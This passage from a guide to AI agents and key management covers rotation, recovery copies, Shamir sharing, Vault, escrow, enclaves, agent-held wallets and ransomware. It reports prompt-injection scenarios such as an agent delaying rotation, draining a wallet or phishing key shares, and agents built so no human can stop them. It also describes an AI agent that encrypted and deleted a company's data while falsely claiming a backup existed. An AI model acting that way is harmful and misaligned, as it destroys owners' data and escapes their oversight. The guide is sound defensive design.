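| Postpone rotation past the age limit | Engineer |
| Delete an old decryption key | Engineer |

The move to post-quantum standards will involve a lot of this irregular work. Someone has to read old code and settings to find where each algorithm is used, and an agent can do much of that without permission to change any keys.

An agent that chooses when to rotate keys can avoid the busiest shopping day, or react at night when a customer reports a leaked password. But a prompt injection could make it keep postponing rotation, or rotate so often that other programs lose access. Engineers can let the agent rotate keys early, up to a set number of times a day, while a fixed program enforces the latest date. An early rotation that goes wrong usually causes an outage that someone can repair, but deleting the wrong decryption key can't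 be repaired in the same way. Even an engineer who approves each deletion will eventually approve a wrong one.

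## Keeping a recovery copy under human control

A company that keeps a recovery copy of a decryption key can still decrypt its data if the original is deleted by mistake. The copy has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that deletes a key while tidying up may delete the copy too. But a thief can use a copy as easily as the original, so a company should copy only the keys it can't replace.

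### Which keys need a copy

The keys a company can't replace are mostly decryption keys. In the current edition of NIST's key management guide, Elaine Barker (2020) considers for each type of key whether a new one could do the job of a lost one:

| Key | Recovery copy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts stored data | Yes, for as long as anyone may need the data | No new key can open old data |
| Wraps stored data keys | Yes, for as long as anyone may need those keys | Losing it loses everything beneath it |
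| Master key used to derive other keys | Yes, if someone may have to derive the same keys again | A new master key gives different results |
| Encrypts data only while it travels | Usually no | Both sides can agree on a new key |
| Private key used to log in | No, if the owner can quickly make a new pair | The service only needs the new public key |
| Private signing key | Usually no | A second copy casts doubt on who signed |
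| Public key that checks signatures | Yes | People still need to check old signatures |
| Key inside a random number generator | Never | A new one works just as well |

For services that can't wait for a new signing key, Barker suggests making a second key pair in advance and distributing its public key, so that the owner can switch to it at once. This is better than keeping a spare copy of the original private key because each private key still exists in only one place.

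A decryption key is also of little use to someone who doesn't know which files it opens or how the software encrypted them. Barker therefore requires that anyone who can recover a key can also recover the information that goes with it. In the draft revision, Barker and Barker also list the danger that the old software or hardware needed to read the data may no longer be available. The engineers should store a copy of the decryption program and its instructions with the backups.

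In the example company, only the database's wrapping key and the backup key need a recovery copy.

### Copying a key that can't leave its service

Both of those keys are in the key management service, which won't release them, so the engineers can't simply copy them. They can instead create a second way to reach the data keys. They make a recovery key pair outside the service, and the backup program wraps each data key twice:

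```
wrapped key 1 = Encrypt(service's wrapping key, data key)
wrapped key 2 = Encrypt(recovery public key, data key)
```

The program stores both wrapped keys with the backup. Engineers normally use the first. If someone deletes the service's key, engineers can unwrap the second with only the recovery private key. The same method works for the database, though an engineer has to wrap its existing data keys once by hand.

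The agent needs only the recovery public key, so it can make a recovery copy every night without being able to open one later. But an attacker who controls the agent could replace the public key with their own, and then the attacker could open the backups through the second wrapped key while the company could not. So the engineers should keep the public key where the agent can't change it. They should also choose a post-quantum algorithm, because a thief can copy a backup now and wait years for someone to break the encryption around its data key.

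### Shamir's secret sharing

The recovery private key opens every backup, so the company has to decide who keeps it. If only one person has it, the company could lose it in a house fire or through a resignation. More copies make loss less likely, but as Barker and Barker point out, each copy gives a thief another place to break into or another person to corrupt.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. If the key were simply cut into five pieces, each holder would know a fifth of it, and losing any one piece would make the rest useless.

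The method works because two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. To require three shares, the software picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each holder a different point on it. Any three holders can work out the parabola and find the secret where it crosses the axis. Two holders can't, because parabolas through their two points cross the axis at every possible height.

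The software does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Take the prime 31 and the secret 13. The software picks two random numbers, here 7 and 5, and computes

f(x) = 13 + 7x + 5x² (mod 31).

| Holder (x) | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 + 7 + 5 = 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 13 + 14 + 20 = 47 | 16 |
| 3 | 13 + 21 + 45 = 79 | 17 |
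| 4 | 13 + 28 + 80 = 121 | 28 |
| 5 | 13 + 35 + 125 = 173 | 18 |

Suppose holders 1, 3 and 5 meet to rebuild the secret. They multiply each share by a weight and add the results. Holder i's weight is the product of xⱼ/(xⱼ − xᵢ) over the other two holders, j. For holder 1 this is

(3 × 5) / ((3 − 1) × (5 − 1)) = 15/8.

Dividing by 8 modulo 31 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 1. The weight is therefore 15 × 4 = 60, or 29 after removing 31. The same method gives 22 for holder 3 and 12 for holder 5. Then

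29 × 25 + 22 × 17 + 12 × 18 = 1,315 = 42 × 31 + 13,

and the remainder is 13, the secret.

Now suppose a thief has only shares 1 and 3. If y is the missing share from holder 5, the secret is 29 × 25 + 22 × 17 + 12y, which simplifies to 14 + 12y modulo 31. Each of the 31 possible values of y gives a different secret, and all 31 secrets are still equally likely, so the thief has learned nothing about the secret from the two shares. For a 256-bit key, the software uses a much larger prime, and the thief faces more than 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

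Shamir also shows how to replace the shares without changing the key. The software keeps 13 as the first number, picks new random values in place of 7 and 5, and gives out the new points. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so a thief who steals one share this year and two next year can't rebuild the key if the company replaced the shares in between. Replacing shares is also useful when a holder leaves, but any three old shares still rebuild the key, so the remaining holders must destroy theirs.

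### How much splitting a key helps

Suppose that over some period each holder has a 5% chance of losing what they hold and a 5% chance that a thief copies it, independently of the others. With five shares and a threshold of three, the company loses the key only if at least three holders lose their shares. The chance is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

A thief also needs three shares, so the chance of theft is the same.

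| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five full copies | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| Any 2 of 3 shares | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Any 2 of 5 shares | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 5 shares | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 shares | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Five full copies of the key almost rule out loss, but they make theft more than four times as likely as with one holder. Splitting the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, cuts both risks to about a fortieth of what they are with one holder. A company that fears loss more than theft can require fewer shares. Adding holders without requiring more shares makes theft more likely. If any three of 11 shares could rebuild the key, the chance of theft would be about 1.5%.

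The example company could give shares to its two engineers, the finance manager, the managing director and an outside lawyer. The engineers couldn't rebuild the key by themselves, but the other three could if both engineers left. This also provides dual control, meaning that a sensitive operation needs two people. Some industries require dual control for certain keys.

These figures depend on the holders being independent, which they aren't if one agent can reach several of their shares. Suppose three holders save their shares on the company's shared drive, which the operations agent can read, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker takes over the agent. The chance of theft rises from 0.12% to about 5.1%, slightly higher than with one holder. If the agent can also delete files, the chance of loss rises by as much, because the two remaining shares can't rebuild the key. Even with only two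 shares on the drive, the chance of theft would be about 0.8%, seven times the figure in the table.

When any k of n shares can rebuild a key, an agent that can read k shares has the key, and one that can delete n − k + 1 shares can destroy it. Engineers who inventory what an agent can reach should look for shares as well as keys, and they should find none. A share written on paper and kept in a safe meets that standard, unless the holder photographs it with a phone that uploads photos to an account the agent can open.

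### Vault's unseal keys and recovery keys

The secrets manager HashiCorp Vault has Shamir's method built in. Vault encrypts its data with an encryption key, encrypts that key with a root key, and encrypts the root key with an unseal key. A Vault server starts "sealed", meaning it can find its stored data but can't decrypt it. In the default setup, described in HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*, people hold shares of the unseal key and enter enough of them to unseal the server. They can enter their shares from different computers, so no holder has to show a share to another.

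Holders have to enter their shares again after every restart, separately for each Vault server. A company with three servers, a threshold of three shares and one restart per server each month would need 108 entries a year. Holders who are tired of night calls may start keeping their shares on their laptops, where a coding agent could read them. Sealing Vault takes only one person or program with root privileges, so an agent with those privileges could stop every program that depends on Vault until enough holders are available to unseal it.

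With auto unseal, nobody has to be called at night to unseal Vault, because it uses a hardware security module or a cloud key management service to decrypt the root key whenever it starts. When Vault is set up this way, people receive shares of a "recovery key" instead of the unseal key.

The name "recovery key" is misleading, because recovery keys can't decrypt the root key. They only authorize certain operations, such as creating a new root token. If the cloud service is down, Vault can't start, even if everyone who holds a share of the recovery key is present. If someone permanently deletes the cloud key, nobody can open the store again, even from a backup, according to an older version of HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*. The root key in the backup is encrypted, and only the deleted key could decrypt it.

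While the cloud key still works, a company can switch back to ordinary unseal shares. The holders authorize the change with their recovery keys, which then become the unseal keys. Both the old and the new method must be working during the switch, so it only helps if the company makes it before the cloud key fails.

HashiCorp recommends strict limits on who can manage the cloud key. The paid version of Vault can use two or three automatic services at once and start if any one is available. HashiCorp suggests choosing services that are unlikely to fail together, such as keys in different regions from different cloud providers. But the extra seal can't be a set of key shares held by people. A proposal for OpenBao, an open-source relative of Vault, would allow several seals in one configuration.

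A small company may only need to keep a copy of every decryption key outside Vault. Most of the other secrets in Vault are credentials that the staff can replace, so losing the store would mean several days of work but no lost data.

### The key ceremony

A key ceremony is a meeting at which people create and divide an important key while watching each other do it. The formality guards against two problems: a single person keeping a secret copy, and everyone going home with shares that don't work. For the example company, the order could be:

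1. Write down the rules. Barker and Barker want a recovery policy to settle who may ask for the key, under what conditions, who will hear about it, and who may change the policy.
2. Wipe a laptop, disconnect it from every network, and install only the key software. No agent runs on it.
3. Generate the recovery key pair and write down the public key's hash.
4. Split the private key and give each holder one share, without showing it to the others.
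5. Encrypt a test file with the public key and erase the private key. Rebuild it from shares 1, 2 and 3 and open the file. Erase it again and repeat with shares 3, 4 and 5, so that every share gets a test.
6. Save the public key, then wipe the laptop.
7. Install the public key in the backup program and check its hash against the written one.
8. Store the shares in separate places and add the key to the register.

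Paper is a reasonable choice for the shares. Barker and Barker caution that flash drives can lose data after a long time without power, and that smart cards have limited lifetimes. The register entry could look like this:

```
Name:            backup-recovery-2026-12
Type:            decryption key (private half of a recovery pair)
Opens:           every backup made with this public key
Shares:          5, any 3 rebuild the key
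Holders:         two engineers, finance manager,
                 managing director, outside lawyer
Who may ask:     either engineer or the managing director
Who is told:     all five holders
Destroy when:    the last of these backups has expired
Last test:       date, backups opened, time taken
```

An agent can draft the instructions and find a date that suits everyone, but it should not run the ceremony. The setup command in HashiCorp's Vault gives all the shares to whoever runs it, so if an agent ran it, they would all appear in the transcript. The command has an option to encrypt each share to its holder's public key, which hides the shares even from the person running the command.

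After the ceremony, holders should not send a share by chat or email. An attacker, or an agent following planted instructions, could pose as an engineer, write to three holders claiming an emergency, and ask for their shares. This trick fails if the holders always bring their shares to a meeting in person.

### Testing a restore

A recovery copy can be useless without anyone noticing, because nobody needs it while the main key works. The backup program may be using an old public key, or a holder may have thrown out a share with some old papers. An ordinary restore doesn't reveal this because it uses the key management service. The test has to assume that the service's key is gone:

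1. A person, not the agent, picks two backups, such as last night's and the oldest one.
2. An engineer copies them to a wiped, disconnected laptop, along with the stored software and instructions.
3. Three holders bring their shares. The group changes each time, and now and then it includes neither engineer.
4. They rebuild the private key, unwrap the second copy of each data key, and decrypt the backups.
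5. Someone loads the databases and checks them against known facts, such as the number of customers and the details of one order from that day.
6. They wipe the laptop and record how long the test took and what went wrong.

The group without an engineer will probably find the most faults, since it has to rely on the written instructions.

One Vault user in *Best Practice for Securely Storing Vault Key Shares and Initial Root Tokens*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, describes a team that practises its ceremony twice a year and whenever the key holders change. That is a sensible minimum for a small company. But if the backup program started writing faulty recovery copies the day after a test, about 180 nights of backups would depend on the service's key alone by the next test. Testing again after any change to the backup program would catch many of these faults sooner.

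Barker and Barker advise owners to stop encrypting with a recovered key as soon as possible, because recovery may have exposed it. The company can do this by combining each test with the ceremony for the next key pair. The holders keep each old share until the last backup that needs it has expired. With a new pair every six months and backups kept for a year, each holder would have about three shares at a time.

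### The dispute over key escrow

Key escrow means keeping a copy of a key, or the means to rebuild it, with someone other than its daily user. Many cryptographers distrust it, mainly because governments have repeatedly proposed it as a way to read other people's messages.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government planned to split between two federal agencies. With each call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's own key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the call. The administration argued that the chip would give the public strong encryption while still allowing lawful wiretaps of criminals, and that nobody had to buy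 it.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, a 1994 paper by Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a caller could use the government's encryption while sending an access field that the police could not use to decrypt the call. The receiving chip accepted a call only if the access field passed a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed to detect errors, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A program could try random fields on a prototype device until one passed, which would take about 42 minutes on average.

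Blaze's attack defeated the wiretap and left the call private, but it also matters to a company that makes its own recovery copies. The receiving chip could check that the field looked right, but not that the police could use it. A backup account that checks only whether a second wrapped key is present has the same weakness, so people have to test some of the backups by opening them.

By 1997 the US government was promoting a broader scheme in which outside organisations would keep recovery keys. It wanted access to communications as well as stored files, at any hour, within about two hours of a request and without the user's knowledge. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Blaze, argued that this would be expensive and would weaken security by creating a new route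 to the data, collecting valuable keys in a few places, and giving many insiders the chance to abuse them. Nobody had built a secure system of that kind on the necessary scale.

The group accepted that businesses have reason to recover their own stored data. But a business rarely needs the keys to its past communications, since it can usually send a message again, and it doesn't need anyone else to keep its signing keys. NIST makes much the same distinction in its advice on which keys to back up.

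The argument returned when British and American leaders complained that encryption kept police from getting evidence even with a warrant. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), written by all eleven members of the 1997 group and four new co-authors, argued that guaranteed government access would now do more damage because people relied on the internet for far more. Many systems had also adopted forward secrecy, which means deleting the key to each conversation so that someone who steals keys later can't read it, and guaranteed access would conflict with this practice. The paper also asked which governments would get access, since a company that sells phones in many countries could receive demands from all of them.

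These technical objections are strong, though they don't settle how much weight society should give to the evidence that police lose. Some apply to a company's recovery of its own data, and others don't:

| Objection to government access | Does it apply to a company's own recovery copy? |
|---|---|
| Many agencies need fast access at any hour | No, a few people can take a day |
| Several countries may demand access | Not to the design, though courts can still order a company to hand over data |
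| The system must keep keys it would otherwise delete | No, if the company copies only the keys to stored data |
| One collection of keys opens everything | Yes, but separate keys for separate data limit the damage |
| Insiders can abuse their access | Yes, but a threshold means that several have to cooperate |
| Extra machinery brings extra flaws | Yes, on a smaller scale |
| The person concerned doesn't know | Yes, when the data is about employees or customers |

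In the last row, "its own data" is ambiguous because the example company owns its database, but the records are about its customers. Barker and Barker suggest that an organisation could notify an employee when it recovers their key because they are away, but might not when it is monitoring them. A company can therefore use a recovery system built for emergencies to read people's files in secret. Telling all five holders about every recovery makes that harder, especially if one of them is an outside lawyer.

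A company that keeps a recovery copy also can't truthfully tell a customer or a court that it is unable to decrypt the data. Most companies have no reason to make that claim, but some services promise users that nobody at the company can read what they store. Such a service would break its promise by keeping a key that three employees can rebuild.

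## Deciding whether an agent may be the only key holder

A service can keep that kind of promise by letting software hold the only key. Few companies would want this for their own customer database, but some developers have deliberately built agents whose secrets no person could read. They put the secrets in an enclave, which hides them even from the computer's administrator.

### What an enclave proves

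Engineers also call an enclave a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so someone who controls the rest of the computer sees only ciphertext. Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine this way, which is large enough to run an agent's software.

Outsiders also need to know which program is inside. The chip can tell them through remote attestation, which works as follows:

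1. The chip computes a hash of the software as it loads.
2. The program generates a key pair inside the enclave and gives the public key to the chip.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the hash, the public key and the version of its own firmware.
4. An outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, and compares the hash with that of the published program.

If everything matches, a message signed with the private key must have come from that program.

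A machine usually loads several pieces of software in turn, and the chip combines their hashes into one value. The chip starts with r₀ = 0 and computes rᵢ = SHA-384(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ), where mᵢ is the hash of piece i and ‖ joins two values end to end. Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community* shows how anyone can repeat this calculation from a log. Loading an extra program would change the final value.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so somebody still has to read the code. It also doesn't show who has the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 article by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware for its enclaves, and anyone who runs it on a suitable machine in a basement gets an attestation that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

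The location matters because of two attacks that researchers published in autumn 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail. With about $1,000 of equipment, someone with physical access to the machine can record the traffic between processor and memory and extract the key that signs attestations. They can then forge an attestation for any program, even one running outside an enclave. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes and works on recent Intel processors.

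*TEE.fail* (2025) repeats Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that enclaves are supposed to resist exactly this threat, physical access. An enclave in a guarded data centre still keeps out most thieves and curious employees. An enclave on a machine in the operator's own office proves little to outsiders, because the operator could have carried out the attack.

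Anyone who relies on an enclave therefore trusts the chip maker and whoever runs the building. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* acknowledges that the company keeps its own enclaves with cloud providers it trusts not to tamper with them. Governments can also order a provider to cooperate in secret. The Ritual employee's article notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer.

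### TEE_HEE

On 29 October 2024, developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, launched an agent called TEE_HEE. It posted every 30 minutes from an account on the social network X and had an Ethereum wallet. A blockchain is a public record of payments that many computers keep. Anyone who has a wallet's private key can spend the money in it.

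Nous Research explains that followers of earlier agents couldn't tell whether a person was writing the posts. The developers of such an agent could promise to forget its password, but nobody could check that they had.

TEE_HEE's program generated the wallet's private key and the passwords for the X account and its linked email address inside the enclave. The developers never saw them. They also couldn't reset the X password, because the account had no phone number and the email address had no recovery option. The program produced its attestation, which included the account's name, only after taking over the account. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account credentials in a log for the administrator. The write-up doesn't mention a similar release of the wallet's key.

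| Power | First seven days | After the release | If the machine broke on day three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post from the X account | Agent | Agent and administrator | Nobody, unless X restored access |
| Spend from the wallet | Agent | Agent | Nobody |
| Stop the agent | Developers | Developers | It has already stopped |

(The last column assumes that the program left no copy of its secrets that a new enclave could open.)

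During the first week, the developers could "pull the power plug", but they couldn't post as the agent or spend its money. If TEE_HEE had started insulting people, the developers could have stopped it within minutes, but they would have needed X's help to delete the insults or apologise from the same account.

Switching off the machine would have left the money in the wallet, because the balance is recorded on the blockchain. Anyone could still have seen the balance and added to it, but nobody could have spent it. An enclave program can save an encrypted copy of its key and reopen it after a restart, but reopening it may require the same processor or the same version of the program. Engineers should test this recovery with an empty wallet before anyone puts money in a real one.

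The release was due on 5 November 2024. It is unclear whether the administrator used the credentials or what happened to the wallet. Either way, once the program released the password, the attestation could no longer prove that the agent had written a new post.

The proof had gaps even in the first week. The language model ran outside the enclave, and the agent reached it through the OpenRouter service, so someone at OpenRouter could in principle have written the posts without knowing the password. The developers also couldn't publish the file that started the program, because it contained API keys. Phala describes a workaround, a mathematical proof that the file named the right program. This proof revealed nothing about the file's other settings, so outsiders had to take those on trust.

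It is also easy to overstate what attestation proves. A stranger launched a cryptocurrency called $TEE 34 minutes after the developers announced the agent, and Phala argued that the attestation made it easy to verify that the two had no connection. The attestation could help show that the agent's program didn't create the currency, but not what the developers did with their own accounts.

### Agents with wallets in 2026

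Agents that control their own money are still unusual. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which classifies agents that use blockchains, finds that most current work is on agents that assist people, and that few agents are fully independent and cover their own costs.

The best-known experiment is Spore.fun, which also began in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that its agents run in enclaves, hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue cryptocurrencies to pay for computing, and create successor agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes them as agents that no human can intervene to stop.

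That is true of the enclave, but an agent still needs a machine to run on. Qu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that even a well-funded agent stops when its host shuts the machine down, unless it has copies elsewhere. To survive determined opponents, it would have to start new copies faster than people could remove them. In April 2026 the researchers knew of no fully independent agent, and most agents with wallets relied on one source of income, typically novelty cryptocurrencies.

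An agent can also have "its own key" without being the only holder. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent whose neural network is computed from its private key, so the blockchain rejects the agent's next step if someone swaps the network. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test blockchain, but Suzuki notes that the design doesn't prevent the host's operator from halting or seizing it. A buyer who hears that an agent has its own wallet should ask where the key is and who else can read it.

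### Why anyone would want this

TEE_HEE's developers wanted to prove to strangers that they were not interfering with it. Such proof matters more when money is involved. If an agent judges a competition or holds a deposit for two parties who distrust each other, both will want to know that the operator can't secretly overrule it.

Sole custody can also protect users from the operator's staff. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, a post on Flashbots' forum, describes a magic show that needed to post one message from each player's X account. The permission X offered was much broader, and the show's owner could have kept the tokens and used them later, or had them stolen. The organisers put the tokens in an enclave so that players could verify that the program would post only once.

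Privacy is a related reason. If nobody at a company can decrypt users' messages, a dishonest employee can't sell them and a court can't make the company hand them over. The Ritual employee's article quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on enclaves at Google, as saying the technology is meant to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive. On this view, an enclave is useful even if a very determined attacker could break it.

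These are good reasons to keep a key away from people, but they rarely require giving a language model free use of it. In the magic show, a broker inside the enclave could hold the tokens and post the message an agent wrote. Players would get the same protection, and a prompt injection couldn't make the broker post twice.

### What can go wrong

An enclave, like a broker, doesn't stop a misled agent from misusing a key. A prompt injection could get the agent to send away everything in its wallet, and the attestation would still be valid.

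Correcting such an agent is difficult because its code is part of the proof that only the agent holds the key. Engineers who can change the program whenever they like can add a line that prints the key, so the agent isn't the only holder. But without changes to the program, they can't fix its faults. A compromise is to publish each update some days before it takes effect, so that outsiders can read it and withdraw their money if they object. However, this also delays urgent security fixes.

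If the machine breaks, no one can recover the key. That may be acceptable for a social media account, but it is serious for a database or other people's money.

Courts would also have trouble. A judge could order TEE_HEE's developers to switch it off, but ordering them to return money from its wallet would be no use. Hu and Fangting consider an even harder case, an agent that keeps trading after its owner dies, with no operator to receive a court order. If the agent runs out of money and stops, anyone can restart it years later by topping up its wallet.

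Qu and colleagues note that the law currently holds developers and operators responsible, not the software. They suggest courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds, while people who enabled or profited from it remain liable. Freezing works if the agent keeps its money in a currency whose issuer can block an account, but nobody can block an ordinary Ethereum wallet. An operator who gives up control may therefore still be liable for harm it can no longer put right.

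### Two people who held the only keys

Companies and governments have made the same mistake with people. In January 2019, the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX announced that its co-founder, Gerald Cotten, had died in India. According to Investment Executive, only Cotten had the necessary login credentials. Customers couldn't withdraw their money, and many people assumed it was still there but out of reach.

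Investigators found that most of the money was gone before Cotten died. The Ontario Securities Commission's *QuadrigaCX*, a staff review that no tribunal has tested, estimates that customers lost at least C$169 million. Cotten lost about C$115 million of this by trading on his own exchange with made-up money, and another C$28 million by speculating with customers' assets on other exchanges. He had been in sole control since 2016, with no proper oversight.

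Lost keys were a believable explanation only because nobody else could check the balance. An agent's wallet is easier to check because anyone who knows its address can see how much it holds. But the balance doesn't show how much the agent owes its customers, so an operator that lets an agent hold other people's money also needs an independent record of those debts.

Terry Childs was the principal engineer of San Francisco's new computer network, which connected more than 65 city departments. According to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), from spring 2007 he alone had the passwords needed to manage the network. He also set up its main devices so that a power cut would erase their settings. When he went on holiday, he gave his manager a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. The manager returned it unopened to show that he hadn't used them, so he never learned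 whether they worked.

On 9 July 2008, Childs's managers told him he was being reassigned and asked for the passwords. He gave them false ones. The network ran without an outage for the next 12 days, but the city couldn't change it or connect new departments. The city also had to postpone work on the building's power supply, because a power loss could have wiped the network's settings. Like TEE_HEE's developers, the city could switch the system off but not take it over.

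Childs gave the real passwords to the mayor on 21 July, from jail. The city spent $646,000 on consultants and $220,000 in staff time. A jury convicted him of denying computer services to an authorised user, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

He argued at trial that he was protecting the network from careless managers, which is much the same as the argument for protecting keys from insiders. He may have been right about some of them, but the network belonged to the city. The city could also pressure him, which wouldn't work on an enclave. A program will release a key only if someone has written code for that before the dispute begins.

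### Arrangements in between

An operator can often get most of the benefit of sole custody while leaving people a way back in.

Timed release suits a task with a natural end. If an agent judges a week-long competition, it can have sole control for that week and hand over the password afterwards. TEE_HEE's version was fragile because the same machine had to survive for seven days to release anything. The program needs a clock that the operator can't move forward. It should also encrypt the password to the administrator's public key instead of printing it in a log that others may read.

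Splitting the key among several people allows it to be recovered if the machine breaks. When the program creates the key, it can use secret sharing to divide the key among five people, any three of whom can rebuild it, and encrypt each share to its holder. If at least three of the five are outside the company, the staff can't rebuild the key by themselves. The operator can no longer claim that nobody can interfere, but it can claim that interfering would take three of the five people named in the published code, which outsiders can check. That is probably a better promise for a customer's deposit, because the deposit can also survive a hardware failure.

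If three holders ask for the key, the program can publicly announce the request and wait a week before handing anything over. This works only if the holders' shares are useless without the program, so the company would need a separate way to get the key if the machine breaks.

Hu and Fangting explore such safeguards in a fictional standard dated 2035, which requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. After attackers forge proof of an owner's death to inherit an agent, the standard adds more witnesses, a period for objections and a delay before any transfer. Finally, an agent hires people to pose as its human owner and inherits itself. The story is speculative, but it suggests that a real company would be sensible to give the agent no say in who the key holders are or who replaces them.

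Spending limits reduce what a mistake can cost, but they protect against theft better than against loss of access. Take an agent with $10,000 in its wallet and a limit of $200 a day, enforced by fixed code in the enclave. If an attacker takes control of the agent and the operator switches it off after three days, the attacker gets at most $600. But nobody can then spend the remaining money, at least $9,400, because only the agent held the key.

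Capping the agent's balance limits how much money a shutdown can strand. Qu and colleagues describe a two-wallet arrangement in which the agent keeps what it needs to operate and sends part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer. If the agent instead sent everything above $500 to a wallet that only the company controls, a shutdown would strand at most $500, plus anything people sent to the agent's address afterwards.

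| Arrangement | Can the operator use the secret unnoticed? | If the machine breaks | If a court demands the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | No | It is lost | Nobody can comply |
| Timed release | Not before the date | It is lost if this happens before the date | The administrator can comply after the date |
| Five shares, any three rebuild the key | Only with enough holders' help | Three holders can recover it | Three holders can comply |
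| Daily limit and a $500 cap | No | About $500 is lost | Nobody can comply, but little is at stake |

The answers in the second column are correct only while the enclave remains secure. An operator can also combine arrangements, for example by splitting the key and capping the balance.

### When to allow it

An agent can reasonably be the only holder of a secret when losing it would do little harm, or when people can cancel it and make another. A signing key that never leaves a chip meets this test, because engineers can replace it. The example company's database and backup keys don't meet it, and no customer has asked for proof that the company's engineers can't read the database.

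The company might still have a good use for an enclave, such as surveying its 40 employees about their managers. Employees may hold back if the engineers could read their answers, and a recovery copy of the key would make that possible. The company could publish a short program that collects the encrypted answers in an enclave at a cloud provider, calculates the average for each question, and then erases the key. If the machine broke halfway through, the company would have to run the survey again.

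## Preparing for data encrypted under a lost key

A company that runs such a survey knows from the start that a failure could destroy the answers, but other companies discover that a key is missing only when they try to read their data. The clearest examples come from ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money for the key. Attackers who lose the key have nothing to sell, so their failures show how easily people and agents mishandle keys, even with a strong reason to keep them.

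### How attackers keep the data recoverable

Established ransomware uses envelope encryption. The attacker generates a key pair on their own computer before the attack and builds the public key into the ransomware. On the victim's machine, the ransomware encrypts the files with a fresh random key and wraps that key with the public key.

The private key never reaches the victim's machine, so investigators can't find it there. If the attacker still has the key, they can decrypt the files months later, even if the program never sent them anything.

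### JADEPUFFER, Sicarii and ENCFORGE

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, describes an attack in which an AI agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items on a company's database server. The title is Sysdig's name for the attacker. The agent used the database's own encryption function and a single random key, which it never wrapped. Its program displayed the key once and never stored it or sent it anywhere. The agent then deleted the original table and the table that recorded earlier versions, and left a ransom note, but paying would not have brought the data back.

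The agent then deleted entire databases. According to a comment in its code, the data had already been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

Sicarii, a ransomware program that criminals began advertising in December 2025, failed in a different way. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, examined it in January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* reports that each time the program ran, it generated a new key pair on the victim's machine, encrypted with it, and threw away the private key. The developers had copied the usual design but generated the key pair in the wrong place. Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) adds that the program used a different 256-bit key for each file and deleted the originals.

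Halcyon has "moderate confidence" that the developers may have used AI-assisted tools, and thinks such tools could have contributed to the error. The error itself is weak evidence that AI was involved, because a careless person could make the same mistake, and Check Point found other signs of inexperience. A member of the group said the group had used AI to build its website, but that doesn't show whether AI wrote the encryption.

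Later in July 2026, the JADEPUFFER attacker returned with a purpose-built program, ENCFORGE, which targets about 180 types of file, including trained AI models. Clark (2026) found in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that ENCFORGE encrypts each run's key with a public key built into the program, as established ransomware does. The ransom note used the same contact address as before.

| Attack | Key that encrypts the data | Key needed to undo it | Can the attacker decrypt? |
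|---|---|---|---|
| JADEPUFFER, first attack | One random key | The same key, displayed once and lost | No |
| Sicarii | A new key for each file | A private key, discarded after each run | No |
| ENCFORGE | A new key for each run | A private key that matches the built-in public key | Yes, if the attacker kept the private key |

In the first JADEPUFFER attack, the agent improvised its encryption script. With ENCFORGE, it ran a finished program already designed to handle the key. An operator can likewise give an agent a tested encryption program instead of having it write a new one for each job.

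### How much the agent did by itself

Sysdig argues that a language model ran the first attack, partly because the attack programs were full of plain-language comments explaining each choice. People rarely write such comments in commands they will use once. Within 31 seconds of one failed login, the attacker sent a 15-line correction that addressed the actual cause. The attacker also responded to text planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

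Clark's remaining evidence, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, is less clear. The address is a standard example from developers' documentation, so a model may have repeated it from its training data. But it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the attacker may have supplied it on purpose.

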